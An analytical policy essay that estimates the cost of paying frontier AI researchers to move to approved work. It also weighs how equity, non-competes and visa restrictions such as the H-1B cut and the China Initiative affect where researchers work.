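The largest reported figures are the least reliable. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said that Meta had offered some of his best staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million. According to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's offers were real and thought them cheap for the value such people create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

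An offer costs nothing until someone accepts it, and the cost of a four-year package is spread over four years. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down a four-year offer of about $125 million from Meta, then accepted one of about $250 million. If the report is right, he agreed to an average of more than $60 million a year, but such contracts are rare.

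Public institutions pay far less than AI companies. The highest standard American civil service salaries are just under $200,000. The national laboratories can pay somewhat more because contractors run them, and they have advertised posts for experienced AI researchers at roughly $150,000 to $250,000. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to about £145,000, or around $190,000. An employee earning Anthropic's reported average would take a pay cut of at least 80% by moving to any of these institutions.

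### The yearly cost in three cases

Some researchers would accept less money to do work they considered safer or more useful. If *N* is the number of people a programme covers, *M* is the yearly package each could earn on the market, and *D* is the pay cut each would accept for approved work, then:

Yearly cost = *N* × (*M* − *D*)

Suppose 5,000 researchers could each earn $2 million a year and would each accept $500,000 less. The programme would have to pay them $1.5 million each, or $7.5 billion a year in total. The table shows the cost if nobody accepts a pay cut and if everyone accepts half pay.

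| People covered | Market package | Cost with no pay cut | Cost at half pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | $20 million | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 5,000 | $2 million | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 20,000 | $1 million | $20 billion | $10 billion |

The figure of 150 people is the upper end of David Luan's guess at how many he would trust to train a frontier model, and $20 million is an assumed figure between the $5 million packages and the few enormous ones. The group may be larger. 华尔街见闻 quotes a headhunter who said that about 200 people in China alone could lead large-scale pre-training. The figure of 5,000 is an estimate of the leading companies' technical staff. If their pay is $3.6 million each rather than $2 million, the middle case costs $18 billion. The last case assumes lower pay because it includes many academics.

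Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. If researchers took no pay cut, the three cases would cost 0.4%, 1.4% and 2.8% of that amount. The governments of the United States and China could afford any of them. But donors gave the Moscow Center $283 million for projects over seven years, which would fund the middle case for only about ten days.

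The formula counts a year's pay but leaves out the equity that researchers would give up by leaving their companies. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Holders could already exercise options worth $50.1 billion, but would generally have to stay at the company to collect the other $48 billion. That amount, for one company, is almost five times the yearly cost of the middle case, though not all of it belongs to researchers and its value changes with the share price. A government could shift the expense to shareholders by requiring companies to let the equity of redirected staff keep vesting.

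### Why the bill would change once the programme began

Companies could raise their offers. According to 宁明亮Seerning, employers base these salaries on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person, because one mistake in a large training run can waste more than a researcher's yearly pay. If a programme hired half of the available experts, companies would have more reason to compete for the rest. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments in June 2026. Together, these would cover the middle case for 13 years.

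High pay also draws people into the field. An ordinary Chinese model researcher now expects annual pay of at least 2 million yuan, up from 1 million a year earlier. Doctoral interns at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn in two days what the average doctoral intern earned in a month two years ago. One graduate student earning 5,000 yuan a day as an intern told a reporter he wanted to finish his degree this year because his manager had said a permanent job could pay 3 million.

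A redirection programme would add to this attraction if it paid anyone who acquired frontier skills. If the pool of 5,000 grew by 15% a year, after three years the programme would cover about 7,600 people and cost $15.2 billion. A government could pay only those who had the skills before a certain date, but people who acquired them later could then take the vacant jobs at AI companies.

Payments would also have to continue for as long as frontier AI remained dangerous. Twenty years of the middle case would cost $200 billion even if neither pay nor the number of researchers rose. The cost might fall if researchers who spent years away from large training runs lost touch with the field and companies stopped wanting them. But if training came to need little computing power, a former researcher with out-of-date skills could catch up at home, and stopping the payments would be risky.

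The cost of redirecting researchers could also fall. 宁明亮Seerning argues that very high pay depends on how much cash a few large buyers have, and Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its business generates. If investors lost faith in AI, researchers might become nearly as cheap to redirect as Soviet scientists were in the 1990s. A ban on frontier development would have a similar effect, because legal employers would stop bidding. Redirection would therefore be much cheaper alongside a ban than in place of one, since without a ban the government would be competing with companies that can earn money from the same people's work.

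Even a generous offer would not persuade everyone. A frontier team needs only 200 people, or 4% of the 5,000, and those who refused would probably include the people most determined to build advanced AI.

### Designing approved work

Safety research is the most obvious work to fund, such as testing models for dangerous skills or studying how they reach their answers. Researchers could also build narrow systems that predict the weather or the shapes of proteins, or develop tools for checking compliance with a treaty, such as confirming what a data centre is running without revealing a company's secrets. Engineers who have managed large training runs would be unusually good at this verification work because they know how someone might hide such a run.

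Approving a research topic does not guarantee that the results will be harmless. In 2017, partly as a contribution to safety, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method in which people compare examples of an AI system's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer. A safety reviewer at the time would almost certainly have approved the work, but OpenAI later used this approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the commercial race.

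A programme would need to keep checking projects after approving them. It could limit each project's computing power and test its models on tasks outside their intended field. If a system for designing proteins started getting better at programming, the reviewers would stop the project and find out why. They would also read papers and code before publication. The reviewers should not work for the host institution, which would have an interest in impressive results. These checks would suit narrow systems better than safety research, because safety researchers who study general models have to work with them.

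National laboratories and universities both have drawbacks as hosts. National laboratories have secure buildings and experience with secret work, but their citizenship rules would exclude many of the people the programme most needs. Universities are open to foreigners, though they have been losing staff to industry. 钟 cites The Atlantic's count of more than 80 professors hired from American universities by Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Well-paid approved posts could bring some of them back, but universities also teach newcomers and publish quickly.

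AI companies could move staff to approved projects without making them leave their colleagues or lose their equity. But those researchers would still talk informally with colleagues training the next frontier model. A new institute with its own computers would be easier to inspect and could admit foreign staff under rules written for the purpose, but it would need enough computing power to attract researchers. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, much of it to serve customers. Even a quarter of that would add about $1.8 billion a year to the programme's cost.

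The contracts should be full time, because the Moscow Center's part-time grants left most of a scientist's year unmonitored. The programme should confirm researchers' experience from employers' records of who had access to training code. It could also ask researchers to report later jobs, and hold back part of their pay until they had completed four years. Holding back pay would give them a reason to stay after the novelty had worn off, but it would also make them dependent on a government that might cancel the scheme.

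A programme aimed at brain-like AI would be cheaper per person. Most neuroscientists earn university salaries, so a secure post and a well-equipped laboratory might be enough to attract them. But if the government made the offer only to people working on certain theories of the brain, everyone else would learn which theories it found most promising.

### Why researchers leave and what they refuse

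Money alone does not keep research staff in place. Meta was making the most famous offers in the industry, yet it hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to data from People in AI. Some of the 785 may have been laid off.

The same data show a median tenure of only 0.8 years for Anthropic's researchers, probably because of fast hiring rather than high turnover. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. If a team grows steadily from 100 to 250 people in a year and nobody leaves, its median tenure is about 0.8 years.

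Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI scientists, left Meta to found a start-up after the company put the much younger Alexandr Wang in charge of its AI work. Wilkins doubts in *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor* that more money would have kept him, since Meta had presumably already paid him a fortune. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a Meta package worth as much as $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed the figure. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, so a refusal may be temporary.

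People are also drawn to interesting work, including work that a redirection programme would have to forbid. Lilian Weng, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, announced in July 2026 that she was leaving because she was exhausted. Two days later, reports said she would lead OpenAI's research on AI that improves itself, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026).

Anthropic's success in hiring may show that a sense of mission matters. 钟 cites a report by the data firm SignalFire, which found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to join Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to join OpenAI. But Anthropic's employees also stood to gain financially. In June 2025 it granted options to buy shares at $2.38, and by the end of the year it valued a share at $17.66. The hiring figures therefore can't show whether engineers joined for the mission or the money.

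Dario Amodei has warned Anthropic staff that a growing number of recruits come for the money. That is a problem for the company, but it could help a redirection programme, because such people would be the easiest to hire away. Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI development for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate said anonymously that he would not be happy. A redirection programme would also ask researchers to give up AI development, but it would pay them to avoid the financial loss.

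Someone who wants to donate a fortune may care little about luxury but still have a strong reason to refuse a pay cut. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, though Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that the pledges are not binding. Other employees who make pledges will receive special shares. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares carry votes on certain limited matters and no right to profits.

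People with strong principles could be easier to recruit if they worry about frontier AI, but harder if they believe their own company is the safest one to build it. Brookings notes that staff at AI companies have opposed military contracts, asked regulators to investigate their employers and resigned when they felt they couldn't change a company's direction. Such staff might accept half their pay to work at an approved institution. The programme's cheapest recruits would then be among the most cautious researchers, and their departure could leave frontier companies with fewer people willing to object.

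### How companies hold on to staff

Companies mainly keep people by making them wait for equity. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, received 14 million options in 2024 that let him buy shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He could use a quarter of them after a year, and the rest became available monthly over the next three years. At the end of 2025, each further month he stayed was worth about $4.8 million. His official pay for 2025 was $720,250, so another employer could not have hired him by doubling it.

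Competition weakens equity as a way to retain staff. OpenAI used to make new employees stay for six months before any of their equity vested, but it has dropped that requirement, according to Origo's *Fizet a ChatGPT* (2026). A stock-market listing weakens it further because staff can sell the shares they already own. Some Anthropic shareholders will be able to sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. An employee who becomes rich that way has less reason to stay or to accept a government's offer.

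A non-compete clause bars someone from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, with exceptions for cases such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, this has also applied to clauses signed in other states. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-competes across the country in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked the rule, and the commission dropped its appeal the next year. California companies can still sue former employees for taking trade secrets, but cannot stop them from using their general skills at a competitor.

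Other countries allow employers to pay people not to work for competitors for a limited time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had stopped some of its British staff from working for competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. Chinese law permits non-competes of up to two years for senior staff and people who know company secrets, but requires the employer to pay them monthly compensation.

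Governments could pay only departing researchers to stay out of the field for a year, which would cost much less than paying every expert. If 10% of the 5,000 frontier staff left their employers each year and each received $2 million, the annual cost would be $1 billion. By the end of the year, rivals would probably have caught up with much of what a departing researcher knew about current methods, though the researcher's good judgement would stay valuable for longer. In the United States, Congress would have to override California's ban on non-compete agreements to make the wait compulsory. The scheme would not restrict the 4,500 people who stayed at their companies and kept training frontier models.

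## Whether restrictions drive researchers elsewhere

Restrictions on AI researchers make a country a less attractive place for them to work. Some researchers leave, others never come, and companies may open laboratories abroad and hire there. In each case, the government cannot oversee those experts.

Whether a particular researcher leaves depends on the alternatives. As a rough rule, someone leaves if

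*V*(home) − *R* < *V*(abroad) − *C*

where *V* is what a year's work in each place is worth to the person, including pay, colleagues and equipment, *R* is the yearly cost of the restriction to them, and *C* is the cost of moving, spread over several years.

Suppose an engineer who trains frontier models values her job at $2 million a year and the best foreign one at $1.5 million, and moving would cost her $200,000 a year. She leaves only if the restriction costs her more than $700,000 a year. A neuroscientist who needs only a few chips might value his job at $150,000 a year and a foreign one at $140,000, with a moving cost of $10,000, so he would leave if the restriction cost him more than $20,000. These figures are invented, but the gap between jobs at home and abroad is probably smaller for people who need little equipment, because more places can offer them what they have now.

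### The deportation of Qian Xuesen

The best-known case is Qian Xuesen, a Shanghai-born rocket scientist who came to the United States as a student in 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and held a security clearance. In 1945 the US military sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun.

The army revoked Qian Xuesen's clearance in June 1950 because of alleged communist ties. Two weeks later he announced that he would resign from the California Institute of Technology, and he prepared to travel to China. Officials detained him for two weeks and seized his luggage, which they thought contained secret papers, but later found nothing classified in it. The immigration service ordered his deportation but delayed it so that his knowledge would go out of date. For five years he lived under surveillance and could not leave Los Angeles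 County without permission.

In 1955 the United States let the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen go to China in exchange for American pilots captured in the Korean War. He went on to lead China's ballistic missile and space programmes. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

The five-year delay failed because Qian could still plan a programme and train engineers after his knowledge of current American projects had gone out of date. Paying AI researchers to wait a year before joining a rival would have the same weakness.

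But Qian's case cannot show how often restrictions drive experts to a rival. People remember him for what he did in China, while scientists who lost their clearances but stayed, such as Oppenheimer, get less attention in this debate. The US government had ordered Qian's deportation, so he didn't simply choose to leave. The Soviet Union supplied China with missiles and advisers in the late 1950s, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps later.

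### American companies that hired abroad

A better test needs many cases and a restriction that affected some employers more than others. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, used the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers, for such a test. The annual limit on new H-1B visas for private companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in the 2004 fiscal year.

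Glennon used data on 2,263 American multinationals to compare companies that had depended heavily on these visas in 2001 with companies that had not applied for any. Employment at the two groups' foreign subsidiaries had followed similar paths before the cut, but afterwards it grew 27% more at subsidiaries of the visa-dependent companies. These companies were also more likely to start doing research in a new country.

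Companies that hire many foreigners might have expanded abroad for other reasons, so Glennon also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008. Applications far exceeded the limit in both years, and officials chose among them at random. Companies added about 0.3 jobs abroad for each position they could not fill because of a visa shortfall. Glennon thinks the true figure is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out subsidiaries in countries new to the company.

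If the same ratio applied to AI, refusing visas to 1,000 researchers would lead American companies to create about 300 jobs abroad. Much of the growth Glennon found was in Canada, India and China. Canada is close to American headquarters and admits skilled workers more easily, so a company can employ a Chinese engineer in Vancouver whom it could not bring to Seattle. American export rules would still cover technology the company sent to Vancouver, but a register of researchers working in the United States would not include the engineer.

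But the ratio may be too high for frontier AI. The typical H-1B application was for an Indian worker in an ordinary computer job, which is easier to move abroad than frontier research. The effect also came mainly from the companies that used the visas most. Glennon counted jobs rather than tracking individuals, so the people hired abroad may not have been the ones who failed to get visas.

### Chinese-born scientists and the China Initiative

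In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, which it described as a campaign against economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in practice it mostly targeted academics of Chinese origin, often for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. The government investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted about two dozen, then dropped the name in early 2022. One of those arrested was Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. Prosecutors dropped all charges against him a year later, but by then his laboratory had closed.

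Xie and colleagues searched a database of more than 200 million papers for authors with common Chinese surnames. They counted scientists as leaving the United States if their first paper listed an American address and their later papers listed only foreign ones. Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the version published in 2023, lists 19,955 departures from 2010 to 2021. The yearly number rose from 900 to 2,621, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

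The summary also says that departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began, but they had already been rising for years. The table compares growth before and after 2018, using the 2022 preprint's yearly counts of scientists who moved to China.

| Field | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | Yearly growth, 2010–2018 | Yearly growth, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
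| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 14% | 15% |
| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 15% | 7% |
| Social sciences and others | 13 | 57 | 75 | 20% | 10% |
| Total | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 14% | 12% |

More people moved each year after 2018, but the growth rate across all fields fell slightly. In engineering and computer science, the category that includes AI, the rate rose from 12% to 15%. If it had stayed at 12%, about 278 people in that category would have moved in 2021, only 20 fewer than the actual number.

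These figures are too rough to rule out a larger effect. The published paper revised the counts, and the pandemic disrupted travel in 2020 and 2021. A scientist's first paper from a new institution may also appear long after the move. Even so, the 75% increase is not a good estimate of how many departures the Initiative caused.

Many more scientists were afraid than left. Between December 2021 and March 2022, 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities answered a survey designed by Xie and colleagues. Among them, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Xie and colleagues warn that the survey probably exaggerates the harm, because it reached people through professional associations and those who felt affected were more likely to answer.

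Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and 84% of that group feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. A register of AI researchers with harsh penalties for paperwork errors could similarly lead researchers to avoid any job or topic that required them to register.

Scientists who stay may also become less productive. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. After the investigations began, American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences, and their work had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the paper had lost access to their funding for several years.

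A few departures can still matter if the right people leave. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist, left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing, where he leads an AI institute at Peking University. He is trying to build general AI that learns from much less data than language models do, so his work is closer to Byrnes's scenario than that of most researchers at frontier companies. An article that circulated on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending Zhu home, but that is weak evidence of why he left.

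### AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

According to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), net migration of AI researchers to the United States fell 80% in 2025, and the country is attracting new talent at its lowest rate in more than a decade.

These researchers do not appear to be going to other countries instead. None of the other 20 countries that Stanford HAI covers had a net gain of more than about 5 in 2025, compared with 26 for the United States. Canada, which had attracted many researchers around 2020, had a net loss of 7.

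India had the largest net loss, at 17, but its losses were once far larger. According to the report, as quoted by ThePrint, India is "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent". The most likely explanation is that many Indian researchers who would once have moved to America are staying in India. The data do not cover researchers in China, so they cannot show whether more Chinese researchers are staying there too.

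The figures also do not show how much of the fall was due to restrictions. The American government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B applications in September 2025, but this could have affected only the last few months of the data. People may also have stayed in their home countries for better jobs.

In June 2026, a temporary order cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, which gave foreign staff a new reason to worry. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, until the industry objected. It is too early to tell whether many people left because of the order.

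China is the main alternative for many of these researchers. It recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has also approached leading foreign researchers with no Chinese ties. But its exit approvals for AI staff may deter some researchers, who might later need permission to leave.

Restrictions may affect less established people most. An analyst quoted by ChinaTechNews expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving across borders because they have money and contacts, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. In that case, tighter visa rules would do little to control today's leading experts and would mainly change where future experts train.

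### Why most researchers stay

Most researchers tolerate a good deal of friction. Nearly nine in ten of the China-educated AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed at American institutions, even though the China Initiative ran for part of that time. Leaving usually means giving up colleagues, pay and computing power all at once.

Glennon notes that companies concentrate research in a few countries, partly because people pass on tacit knowledge best in person. She also cites evidence that immigrants are often less innovative outside the United States. Someone who leaves a frontier laboratory may therefore contribute less elsewhere, which is a loss for the country but would help a government trying to slow AI development.

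Researchers would have less reason to leave if governments coordinated their restrictions. If the country offering the engineer a job worth $1.5 million adopted the same restrictions, her best remaining offer might be worth only $500,000. She would then leave only if the restrictions cost her more than $1.7 million a year, up from $700,000. Because most leading AI conference authors work in the United States or China, an agreement between those two countries alone would remove many of the best alternatives.

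Such an agreement would also give other countries a stronger reason to stay out. As more governments joined, dissatisfied researchers would have fewer places to go, and a country that still welcomed them could hire excellent people cheaply. What they could achieve there would depend on the hardware they needed.

### Who needs a data centre and who needs a few chips

Stanford HAI notes that large-scale computing power is still concentrated in a few countries. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though most do not train frontier models.

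| | Researcher who needs a large data centre | Researcher who needs a few chips |
|---|---|---|
| Possible destinations | The few countries with enough chips and electricity | Almost any country |
| Possible employers | A large company or a government | A university, a small start-up or nobody |
| What the researcher gives up | Pay, colleagues and computing power | Mainly colleagues |
| How other governments could respond | Refuse to sell chips to the host country | Persuade the host country to adopt the same rules |

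A wealthy Gulf state could offer frontier researchers high salaries and plenty of electricity, but it would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which the United States could refuse to license for export. A few major powers could therefore prevent most such moves without persuading every country to restrict its researchers.

That pressure would not work on people who needed only a gaming graphics card. They could carry it in their luggage, and dozens of countries have universities that could employ them. They could also work secretly at home, so those who left would probably be people who wanted to publish openly or work with colleagues without fear of arrest.

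If an agreement covered countries that employed 99% of 20,000 researchers, the other 200 would be outside it even if nobody moved. They could form a frontier team only if some country supplied them with a large data centre. But if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, a handful of them could build it without such a data centre.
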